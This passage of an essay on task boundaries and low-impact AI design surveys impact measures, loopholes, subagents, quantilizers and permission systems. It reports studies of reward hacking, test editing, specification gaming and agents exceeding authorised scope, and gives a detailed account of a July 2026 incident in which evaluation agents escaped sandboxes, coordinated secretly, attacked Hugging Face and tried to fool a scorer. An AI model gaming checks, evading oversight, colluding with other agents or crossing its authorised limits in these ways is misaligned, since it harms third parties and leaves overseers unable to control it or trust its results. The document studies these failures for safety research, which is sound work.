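This is the mediation condition, with the boundary as the mediator. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that a perfect blanket determines anything an observer could work out equally well from the inside or the outside.

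Critch divides the blanket into a passive part P, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part A, through which the inside affects the outside. A person's ears are passive and their hands are active. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks. With V for the inside and E for the environment, the infiltration in one time step is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

which is the information that the environment gives about the next state of the inside and the active part, beyond what the inside and the boundary already give. A robot that drills through the wall of a house causes infiltration, while one that puts a leaflet through the letterbox does not, provided the letterbox belongs to the passive part.

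This measure would miss a fraudulent letter because the letter comes through the letterbox like any other, just as Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for messages does not account for a message's effects. A usable rule would also need an account of consent, since a surgeon has to cross a boundary to help a patient.

Markov blankets were already controversial in biology because the neuroscientist Karl Friston had used them to explain what separates an organism from its surroundings. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that this work conflated a statistical tool with a physical boundary. Pearl's blankets are part of a model, and statisticians use them to identify which variables they can ignore. Showing that a blanket is also a physical boundary takes further argument. Every set of variables in Pearl's networks has a blanket, even an arbitrary set, so having one does not make something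 an organism.

Critch can answer that organisms stand out because they work to keep their Markov blankets intact. This is plausible for a cell, but less so for a company whose staff use their own laptops and whose contractors hold keys to the building. For such a company, the modeller has to decide which variables are inside, and that decision largely determines the boundary.

### Do neural networks learn the same concepts?

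The best-known evidence that different minds learn the same summaries comes from comparisons between neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score was the average share of items that the two lists had in common. Better language models scored higher. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks agreed more with each other.

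Network size can inflate similarity scores. Wider layers raise some measures even when the data are unrelated, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this in 204 pairs of models by shuffling the captions to estimate the scores expected by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity score and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of the data's overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of the overlap between neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

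*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) found that vision and language models agree only coarsely about which pictures are neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the collection and may have little in common with the picture itself. With 15 million pictures to choose from, the overlap between vision and language models' neighbour lists fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62. With the lists lengthened to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories, but a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose while a language model matches it with others of the same make. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about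 100 to 250 words.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both critiques. In a larger collection the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so the falling overlap at least partly reflects a stricter test. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction for picking the best pair of layers can by itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend stayed positive when they compared fixed layers. They consider convergence on the overall arrangement an open question.

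*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models agree on a global structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the data. Shi and colleagues are also sceptical of this more favourable result. About 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly overlaps with the local one.

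Researchers still draw very different conclusions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar patterns may be spurious correlations unless something independent determines what each pattern represents.

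The results support a modest version of the hypothesis for task boundaries, since current networks do share broad categories. But these networks learned from pictures and text that people made, so shared data may explain much of the agreement. The tests provide little evidence about an agent that develops new concepts while inventing a biotechnology.

### Typical cases and edge cases

A boundary also requires agreement about borderline cases, which these comparisons hardly measure. A person and a robot may both recognise every car on an ordinary street, yet disagree about a burnt-out shell, a half-assembled kit or a child's pedal car. Koepke and colleagues found good agreement on broad categories but poor agreement on fine distinctions. This is only indirect evidence about borderline cases, but it is discouraging.

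In the example of Carol's coins, a low average hides cases of high uncertainty. The average uncertainty about the median was 0.058 bits, but nearly all of it came from coins whose bias was within about 0.03 of ½. Both batches are practically certain to have the same median if the bias is 0.9, but the medians differ about half the time if the coin is exactly fair, and the uncertainty is then a full bit. Someone who picks coins at random will rarely get a nearly fair one, but, as with average leakage, an agent that searches for such a coin can pick it every time.

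Discrete concepts would not solve this. There may be no rival concept close to "snow", but sleet is still a borderline case.

Designers could instead leave a margin by forbidding the robot to touch anything that either it or a person might count as a car, much as Naiff and Goel suggest for disagreements about impact. The robot would lose some useful work, such as painting pedal cars, but the designers would no longer need exact agreement about where the concept ends. The robot would still need to recognise doubtful cases, including kinds of object that nobody has seen before.

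## Loopholes at the edge of the boundary

Leaving a margin around doubtful cases makes a boundary's mistakes rarer, but an agent that searches for the best plan may need only one mistake. The argument for expecting it to find one runs as follows:

1. Every written boundary permits some harmful plans by mistake. These plans are its loopholes.
2. The agent compares a very large number of plans.
3. Loopholes often score higher than honest plans, because they escape a cost that honest plans pay.
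4. So the plan with the highest score is likely to be a loophole.

Suppose one plan in every million is a loophole. People who check 1,000 plans at random will almost certainly find none, but an agent that compares a billion plans has about 1,000 loopholes to choose from.

The car-painting example shows why loopholes score well. With μ as the weight of the impact penalty, ordinary painting scores 0.99 − μ and seizing the factories scores 1 − 500μ. If the impact measure misses the seizure entirely, seizing the factories scores 1, which is 0.01 + μ more than ordinary painting. Raising μ therefore increases the loophole's advantage.

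The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose the scores of the billion plans follow a bell curve, and the scores of the 1,000 loopholes follow the same curve shifted upwards.

| Average advantage of a loophole | Chance that the best plan is a loophole |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 1 standard deviation | about 0.03% |
| 2 standard deviations | about 3% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 65% |
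| 4 standard deviations | over 99% |

If the boundary's errors are unrelated to the score, searching for the best plan is no riskier than picking one at random. Limiting the search also reduces the risk, because an agent that compares only 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering a loophole, however highly loopholes score.

Another reason for hope, from Naiff and Goel, is that the measure has to be accurate only for plans with little impact. If it puts the impact of a takeover at 300 instead of 500, the agent still rejects the takeover. The dangerous errors are large impacts recorded as small, and the search favours plans with those errors.

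### Exempting the consequences of success

People whose cars turn pink will notice. If the penalty counts their noticing, the agent has a reason to prevent it, much as an agent that cures cancer might kill people to offset the cure's effects. The designers could exempt everything that follows from success, but if the agent's pink paint consists of microscopic machines that keep copying themselves, their spread also follows from painting the cars, so the exemption covers it.

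To separate the two, the designers could exempt only the typical consequences of the task. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, and very few lead to paint that replicates. But an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radiation as it can, even if most ways of shutting one down release more. Which consequences are typical also depends on how the designers count the ways of doing the task. If they count a million recipes for replicating paint separately, replication becomes typical.

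A causal model gives a more precise test. Setting a car's colour to pink, while changing nothing else, makes the owner notice but doesn't make anything replicate. The designers could therefore exempt only the effects that the colour causes. This requires a world model in which the colour and the paint are separate variables, and it still exempts any harm among those effects, such as accidents when other drivers stare.

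The designers could also abandon a general rule, approve a short list of consequences, and have the agent report every other large effect before it acts. This requires a value judgement, though a much smaller one than a full theory of what people care about would require.

### Helpers outside the limits

An agent can also escape a limit on its own abilities by building a subagent, a second machine that acts on its behalf. Armstrong (2020) illustrates this with a gridworld in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The agent earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty measures how much the agent's ability to reach a red button differs from what it would have been if the agent had stayed idle from the start.

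In one layout, the agent starts eight squares from the red button. If each step multiplies the value of getting there by 0.9, its ability is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the agent's ability would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. If the penalty were weighted heavily enough, the agent would take a long detour if it went itself. Instead, it assembles a second robot from nearby parts and sends that robot down the short corridor. The agent stays eight squares from the red button, so the penalty is zero throughout.

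This works only if the agent gives up control. If it could order the second robot to press the red button, its own ability to get the button pressed would increase, and the penalty would apply.

The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, fares worse. Once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing forever, so its penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does. Armstrong shows that the agent can also build the helper without incurring a penalty. Simulating further ahead does not reliably help, because the helper can behave well in the hypothetical cases used to calculate the penalty and differently in the real one.

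The designers might try to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but they would need to define "helper". Armstrong compares the helper to a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a robot with a fixed program may be just as unable to turn.

Penalties for losing abilities work better than penalties for gaining them. According to the summary tables in *Subagents and impact measures*, helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. The agent may not even need a helper to effectively turn a rule against gaining an ability into a weaker rule against using it. If it could block itself from turning while it walked, it could go straight past the red button without ever gaining the ability to press it.

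Naiff and Goel point out that helpers make no difference to measures such as the twenty billion questions, which count changes in the world no matter who causes them. They add that for measures based on the agent's abilities, persuading a person to do the work could serve the same purpose as building a helper.

### Stand-ins and slow changes

Armstrong also noticed that two agents can each appear to make no difference. Suppose two AIs have the same task and a plan that involves seizing a factory, and either would finish the task if the other stopped.

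| Which AIs are on | Chance that the factory changes hands |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only the first | 0.90 |
| Only the second | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Each AI compares the world as it is with the world in which it alone is off, and finds an impact of zero, although together they raise the chance by 0.88. The designers can use the last row as the baseline for both, but they need to know about every agent that might step in. An agent could also create the problem itself by building a backup during its first task. The backup seems harmless then because it would only do what the agent was going to do anyway, but from the next task onwards, each can stand in for the other. Armstrong and Levinstein's laser scheme avoids this problem because each AI considers only the worlds where the other is off.

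Many small effects can add up in a similar way. For example, the leakage test for the town's temperature has a limit of 0.1 on each action. An action that warms the town by a tenth of a degree has a leakage of about 0.008 and passes easily, but a hundred such actions warm the town by ten degrees, for a total leakage of 0.68. A stepwise baseline does not detect this total, because each comparison starts from a world that already contains the earlier warming. Measuring against the original world does, but it again gives the agent a reason to offset its effects.

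### Changing the measure itself

An agent that alters its own reward gains only a high number. Naiff and Goel think an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its world model, because a model that makes every plan look harmless leaves the agent free to pursue its real goal.

Whether the agent has this incentive depends on how it evaluates the change. If it assesses all the consequences with its present model and measure, it counts the later takeover in full and rates the tampering very badly. If it expects to use the altered measure, the takeover appears to carry no penalty. Tampering also makes the agent's planning worse when it plans with the same model, since an agent that no longer knows who owns the factories will have trouble seizing them. Using a separate model for the penalty removes that protection.

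A cruder version is to alter what the sensors show. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of safety gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models. In one gridworld, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also reach a square from which every tomato looks watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points on the visible score but only 3.41 on the hidden score, which counts tomatoes that are actually watered.

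The prompts did not explain the tasks, so confusion may explain some of this gap. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score for not resisting interruption only because it misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores widened.

### Loopholes that language models use

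Other experiments test whether models exploit the wording of an order. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told each model to keep as many of its possessions as possible but to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials, and still gave only one when it had 10,000. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered "more than one". The model had therefore understood the request, but the experimenters' instruction to keep its possessions gave it a reason to exploit the wording.

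In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They instructed models to follow the specification and to stop if they found a faulty test, so a program could pass only by exploiting a loophole. On realistic tasks with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

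Some models edited the tests even though the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone and wrote programs that gave special answers to the cases being tested. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the special answers. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

Reinforcement learning seems to make this behaviour more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings built for the study, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model can meet its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service model can send its rating link mainly to friendly customers. The paper compares four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.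 In every pair, the later model exploited loopholes more often, by 32% to 170%. Giving models more time to reason had a weaker effect, which varied between settings.

This seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' finding that models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did not exploit the word "some". But distilled models learn by imitating another model's answers, so they may not pick up the habits that models develop when trained with rewards.

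Agents also cross explicit boundaries when the goal lies on the other side. *ScopeBench* (2026) contains 30 computer-security tasks in which the target is always outside the area the user has authorised, so an obedient agent must fail. Depending on the model, an estimated 13% to 66% of runs included a violation. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gave 22 models security puzzles and checked whether they took shortcuts, such as finding published solutions. Without instructions against cheating, 21 of the models cheated, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating.

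Some violations happen because an agent misjudges what the user wants, not because it exploits a loophole. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, many of them vague about what to change or how far to go. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or changed too much. The agents mostly made bad guesses about what the user meant, and there is little sign that they were looking for loopholes. A clearer boundary would help agents that are guessing, but an agent that exploits wording may simply exploit the new wording.

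Clear boundaries also make such agents harder to test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a prompt that spells out the permitted scope does not test whether an agent can infer it, because the agent only has to match its actions to the text.

### Lists of permitted changes

A designer who lists forbidden changes has to think of every harm, and any harm missing from the list is a loophole. An early proposal by Alex Turner, *Worrying about the Vase* (2018, posted as TurnTrout), was whitelisting, which permits a few kinds of change and penalises all others. A gap in a whitelist usually means only that the agent does less useful work.

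The agent divides its surroundings into objects and keeps a set of probabilities for what each one is. If it goes from 95% sure that an object is a vase to 95% sure that it is a broken vase, most of the probability has moved between those two labels. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount moved, unless "vase to broken vase" is on the list of permitted changes. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so permission to mend vases does not include permission to break them.

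In 100 random gridworlds, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases on its way to the goal. The whitelisting agent broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise. Turner was candid about the problems with more capable agents:

- The agent penalises changes that other people make, so it has a reason to stop them, or to seal every object away where nothing can happen to it.
- Someone who wipes a hard drive with a magnet has not changed what kind of object it is, so the penalty is zero.
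- An agent that stops thinking of a floor as one object, and starts thinking of it as many tiles, may no longer count removing the tiles as damage.
- A sufficiently slow change can pass for sensor noise.

In the comments, Abram Demski objected that a penalty on changed beliefs could reward an agent for learning as little as possible. He also worried that some versions would not penalize the effects of an action the agent was already sure it would take. Turner replied that his penalty compares beliefs about the objects at successive moments, so it still penalizes a breakage the agent expected. More broadly, Demski complained that the method might suit house-cleaning robots but would stop helping at some level of capability between those and a superintelligence.

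### Staying close to familiar examples

The encyclopedia entry *conservative concept* suggests shrinking the permitted region until it fits closely around known good examples. Suppose the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a hidden category. "All odd numbers" is a simple guess, but it also admits −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and admits far less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is safer still, but useless for finding new examples.

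The entry applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito. If people show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, it may learn to avoid that poison but not ricin. A conservative learner would stay close to the safe burritos it has seen, so people would not have to think of every poison in advance. It would also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients at a shop, and flag unusual steps for a person to check. This could catch a plan that a faulty impact penalty fails to rule out, such as taking apart stars to make more pink cars, because no one has painted cars that way before.

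But almost every useful plan for the strawberry task would be unusual, and "close to the examples" is itself a boundary. The entry concedes that even a simple and narrow concept may include something dangerous if the search is powerful enough.

### Searching less hard

Designers can weaken the argument at its second premise by changing how the agent chooses. A quantilizer, a design by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, ranks ordinary plans by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. With a billion plans and 1,000 loopholes, the top 1% contains ten million plans. Even if every loophole is among them, the chance of picking one is

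1,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

An agent that always takes the best plan might pick a loophole every time. If it instead picks at random from the top fraction q of plans, it is at most 1/q times as likely to pick a loophole as if it picked at random from all plans.

The bound applies to a single choice. An agent that made 10,000 independent choices would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one loophole. Mild search also fails on hard tasks. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would copy a strawberry, nearly all of the top 1% would fail. The starting collection must also consist mostly of safe plans, which is easier to arrange for painting cars than for inventing biotechnology.

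### Can predicted human judgement replace the boundary?

In the discussion under the Arbital entry *Low impact*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an agent could do without a formal measure of impact and avoid any change that it predicted a person would call problematic. He argued that this should work at least as well as a formal measure. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner will then give every big change at least a 1% chance of being important, and can avoid it or ask about it. Christiano added that machine learning had a better record than definitions written by hand, and that low impact did not look like a concept with a clean definition.

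Yudkowsky's first main worry was that people can check only a limited number of effects. In his example, ten checkers each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total, so nobody looks at a catastrophe that the agent ranks 1,000th on its list of doubtful effects. His second was that a learned concept might fail in some strange case when the agent's options expanded, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If the designers understood the core of low impact, they could at least say what the agent was supposed to have learned.

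Christiano's argument holds for average accuracy, but an agent that optimises against a predictor of human judgement will look for plans that the predictor wrongly approves. Christiano partly anticipated this when he considered the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans might be optimised to seem low-impact.

Later evidence partly supports each of them. Choi and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested could identify what a person meant by "some", so predicting human judgement has turned out easier than many people feared. But some of those models exploited the loophole anyway, so a prediction helps only if the agent's objective gives it a reason to act on it.

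Asking people directly also works, but it has drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models but also lowered their task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. People may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests.

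### Reading an order by its purpose

Economists study incomplete contracts, which leave some situations uncovered because nobody can foresee them all. In a dispute, a court may ask what the parties were trying to achieve, and custom fills many of the remaining gaps. An agent could interpret its instructions the same way. For example, someone who asks for "some" rings wants more than one, and a programmer who supplies tests wants a program that works.

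*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Turner et al., states part of this idea mathematically. The agent's orders are an imperfect stand-in for a true objective that it will learn only later, so it does best by trading off progress on the stated task against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. The researchers tested this in two gridworlds. As with attainable utility preservation, the designers still have to choose which objectives to include.

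A court can punish a party who reads a contract in bad faith, but an agent that has taken over the world would be much harder to punish. An agent that understands the purpose of every order has also learned a good deal about human values, and low impact was supposed to make that learning unnecessary.

Interpreting a request by its purpose can widen a boundary as well as narrow it. In one group of tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the user asks for something limited, such as a reply to a customer about an outage, and a related internal ticket also exists. Models made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of these runs, for example by also commenting on the ticket, as a helpful colleague might. Three annotators judged a sample of actions from the whole benchmark. They reached a clear majority on 78 actions, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's boundary on 72 of them. On some others, they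 could not settle whether the user had given permission.

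## Task boundaries written for today's AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents have to limit what they can do before everyone agrees on whether a user gave permission. They use rules in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret, and software that blocks certain actions however the model interprets the rules. These agents edit code, send email and book travel, so the task domain is mostly a set of files, accounts and budgets.

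### Rules that the model interprets

OpenAI (2025) set out detailed rules of the first kind in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Before an agent works on its own, it and the user need a shared "scope of autonomy" that settles

- which sub-goals the agent may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data accessed;
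- when the agent must stop and ask.

Sometimes the product fixes the scope. If a user has switched on automatic edits in a coding assistant, the assistant may change the code without asking. In other cases the agent proposes a scope. If asked to book a business trip to London, it might suggest flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then wait for the user to agree. After that it must stay within the agreed scope, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. For example, it may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

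Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small. OpenAI's examples range from deleting files to using up the user's time and money by generating text. Because every agent uses some time and money, OpenAI asks for side effects in proportion to the task. It also prefers reversible actions. An agent told to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead, and it should back up data before a step that it cannot undo. Similarly, Weld and Etzioni's planner copied a file to tape before deleting it.

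The rules also include a null action: if two of the most basic rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Doing nothing is easy for a chatbot, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. OpenAI partly addresses this by telling agents to plan for a sudden shutdown before they do anything irreversible.

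OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. The model has to judge for itself what it could have foreseen, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein gave a formula for foreseeability.

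Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Two of the changes he describes affect task boundaries:

- OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can. Mowshowitz regrets this, although the Claude Opus model he consulted thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.
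- A new note tells models not to get round a prohibition by delegating or by acting indirectly. This is aimed at the same gap as Armstrong's robot that sends a helper past the red button.

One root-level rule requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An agent that understands the reasons for a limit may better handle a case that no rule covers. But rules make it easier for an auditor to check a log of actions and for a user to predict what the agent will do.

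Either kind of text works only as well as models are trained to follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version of the Model Spec, points out that the spec describes intended behaviour and that OpenAI admits its production models do not yet fully match it.

### Permissions that software enforces

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. The 2025 Model Spec applies this principle to agents. OpenAI wants the platform to store each scope as a record that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, limits on how the agent may use them, a deadline, a maximum cost and any other details in free text.

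Suppose a company tells a coding agent to "fix the failing test". The test checks a function that adds tax to an invoice. It expects a total of 108, and the function returns 100. The record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | file editor, test runner |
| Limits on tools | may read the whole project; may write only in the billing folder; may not edit tests; no internet |
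| Latest time | 30 minutes from now |
| Maximum cost | $5 |
| Further details | "Keep the layout of the invoices" |

An enforcement program, which the agent must not be able to alter, then handles every action in the same way:

1. The agent asks to do something, such as overwrite a file.
2. The program looks for the tool on the permitted list and refuses the request if the tool isn't there.
3. It compares the details, such as the file's location, with the limits on that tool.
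4. It checks the time and the money spent so far.
5. If everything passes, it carries out the action and logs it. If not, it refuses, and the agent can ask the user for a wider scope.

None of these steps requires a prediction. The program only compares a file's location with a list, so unlike an impact penalty, it doesn't depend on the agent's world model, and its result doesn't change as the agent learns more physics. Like the output channels in earlier sections, the program restricts what the agent *can* affect, but both control only the routes that somebody has listed. The program also can't check whether the model follows the instruction about layout.

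Tight permissions can make an agent less useful, as happened when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from their models. They also make the agent ask for approval more often, and OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions could get used to approving everything.

### "Fix the failing test" under both methods

The next table assumes that the model understands the written rules and obeys them.

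| What the agent might do | Written rules | Enforced permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing tax to the function | allow | allow |
| Change the test so that it expects 100 | forbid | block |
| Make the function return 108 for this one invoice | forbid | allow |
| Update a shared library that other teams use | ask first | block |
| Obey a comment in the code that says to email the customer list to a stranger | forbid | block |
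| Add the tax correctly, which raises tomorrow's real invoices | tell the user | allow |

The third row shows the main weakness of permissions. The agent edits a permitted file with a permitted tool, and the test passes. Only the purpose of the order rules out the edit, because the company wants correct invoices, not just a passing test. The Model Spec requires a model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording.

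Permissions also don't cover the last row, where the agent has done exactly what the company asked. If another program already adds the tax later, customers will now pay it twice. A thoughtful agent would look for that program or mention the risk, but a list of permitted folders won't make it do either.

Permissions can also block good work. If the law has changed and 100 is now the correct total, the right fix is to edit the test, which the record forbids. The agent then has to explain the problem and ask for permission.

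Unlike written rules, permissions don't depend on the model's cooperation. If the model misreads the written rules or deliberately breaks them, every entry in the middle column may be wrong at once, but the right-hand column doesn't change unless the agent can exploit a flaw in the enforcement program.

### Why chaos hardly matters for files

Counting changes works quite well for the coding agent's files, although it was hopeless for air molecules. Heat from the agent's computer will change next month's weather but not the billing folder. Small disturbances grow in the atmosphere, but they die out in a file because digital hardware pulls slightly disturbed voltages back to 0 or 1. The company can copy the project before the agent starts and compare the two versions afterwards to get an exact list of changed files. An honest repair might change one file, and a disastrous one might delete 3,000.

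The baseline is also easier to establish. If two colleagues edit the project while the agent is working, the log shows who made each change, so nobody needs to estimate what the files would have looked like without the agent.

Software, like the weather, can be very sensitive to small changes, and one wrong character may stop a payment system. But programmers can usually run the changed program on a copy of the system, see it fail, and restore the old version, which nobody can do with the weather.

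If the boundary has to cover everything that follows from a change, chaos becomes a problem again. An email or a higher invoice affects what people do, and after a few years those effects are as hard to trace as the butterfly's. Developers mostly avoid the problem by limiting the agent's own acts, such as writing a file, sending a message or spending money. The permissions therefore don't cover what a permitted act leads to, much as Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty doesn't count the effects of an exempted message.

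### What the measured rates count

The rates of out-of-scope action in the benchmarks from earlier sections ranged from about 13% to about 68%, mainly because researchers tried to provoke violations in different ways. *Task Success Is Not Enough* used office tasks. Ji and colleagues used requests that were often vague and left out runs where the agent did nothing. *ScopeBench* used tasks that agents could not complete without a violation. An ordinary user with a clear request should expect a lower rate than that found in any test designed to provoke violations.

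METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, has documented dozens of real incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from that count without knowing how many runs went well.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym that named a target program and one vulnerability. The agent had to use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

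The intended domain included only the agent's own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the target program, and a shared internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Their instructions were to use only the named vulnerability, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

Some agents escaped their sandboxes through the package service. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the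 attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

A boundary can fail because it is unclear, because nothing enforces it, or because the agent knowingly crosses it. Ji and colleagues' coding agents mostly faced unclear boundaries. In July, a boundary failed both because nothing enforced it and because the agent knowingly crossed it.

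The limits were mostly clear. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They could have been confused about who could give orders, because agents on the message board assigned each other work. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have made these assignments look legitimate. Under the 2025 Model Spec, text that reaches a model through a tool has no authority of its own, so another agent's note could not have widened the task's scope.

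Enforcement failed at several points. The package service did not keep the agents apart, and it had flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. METR thinks these classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this.

People missed warnings as well. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrative control of the package service. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand how important the message board was. Agents had a new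 board running on July 8, and it was July 19 before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack.

**The agents also had a motive to cross the limits.** ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named vulnerability. An agent given one of these tasks can score only by using a loophole.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI was not checking how they had obtained it. But the research paper on ExploitGym, which they had read, led them to believe that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool this scorer. METR concludes that they attacked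 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This differs from early news coverage, such as The Decoder's, which described an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found that motive less important, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In OpenAI's broader account, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

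On either reading, the outside company was only a means to a score. The task didn't mention Hugging Face, and the agents gained no reward for leaving it alone. In the terms of earlier sections, the agents had a control incentive over the scorer, and their belief that someone was enforcing the rule gave them a reason to attack the enforcement.

### How many agents joined, and how many refused

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board, most of which probably had impossible tasks and had spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat.

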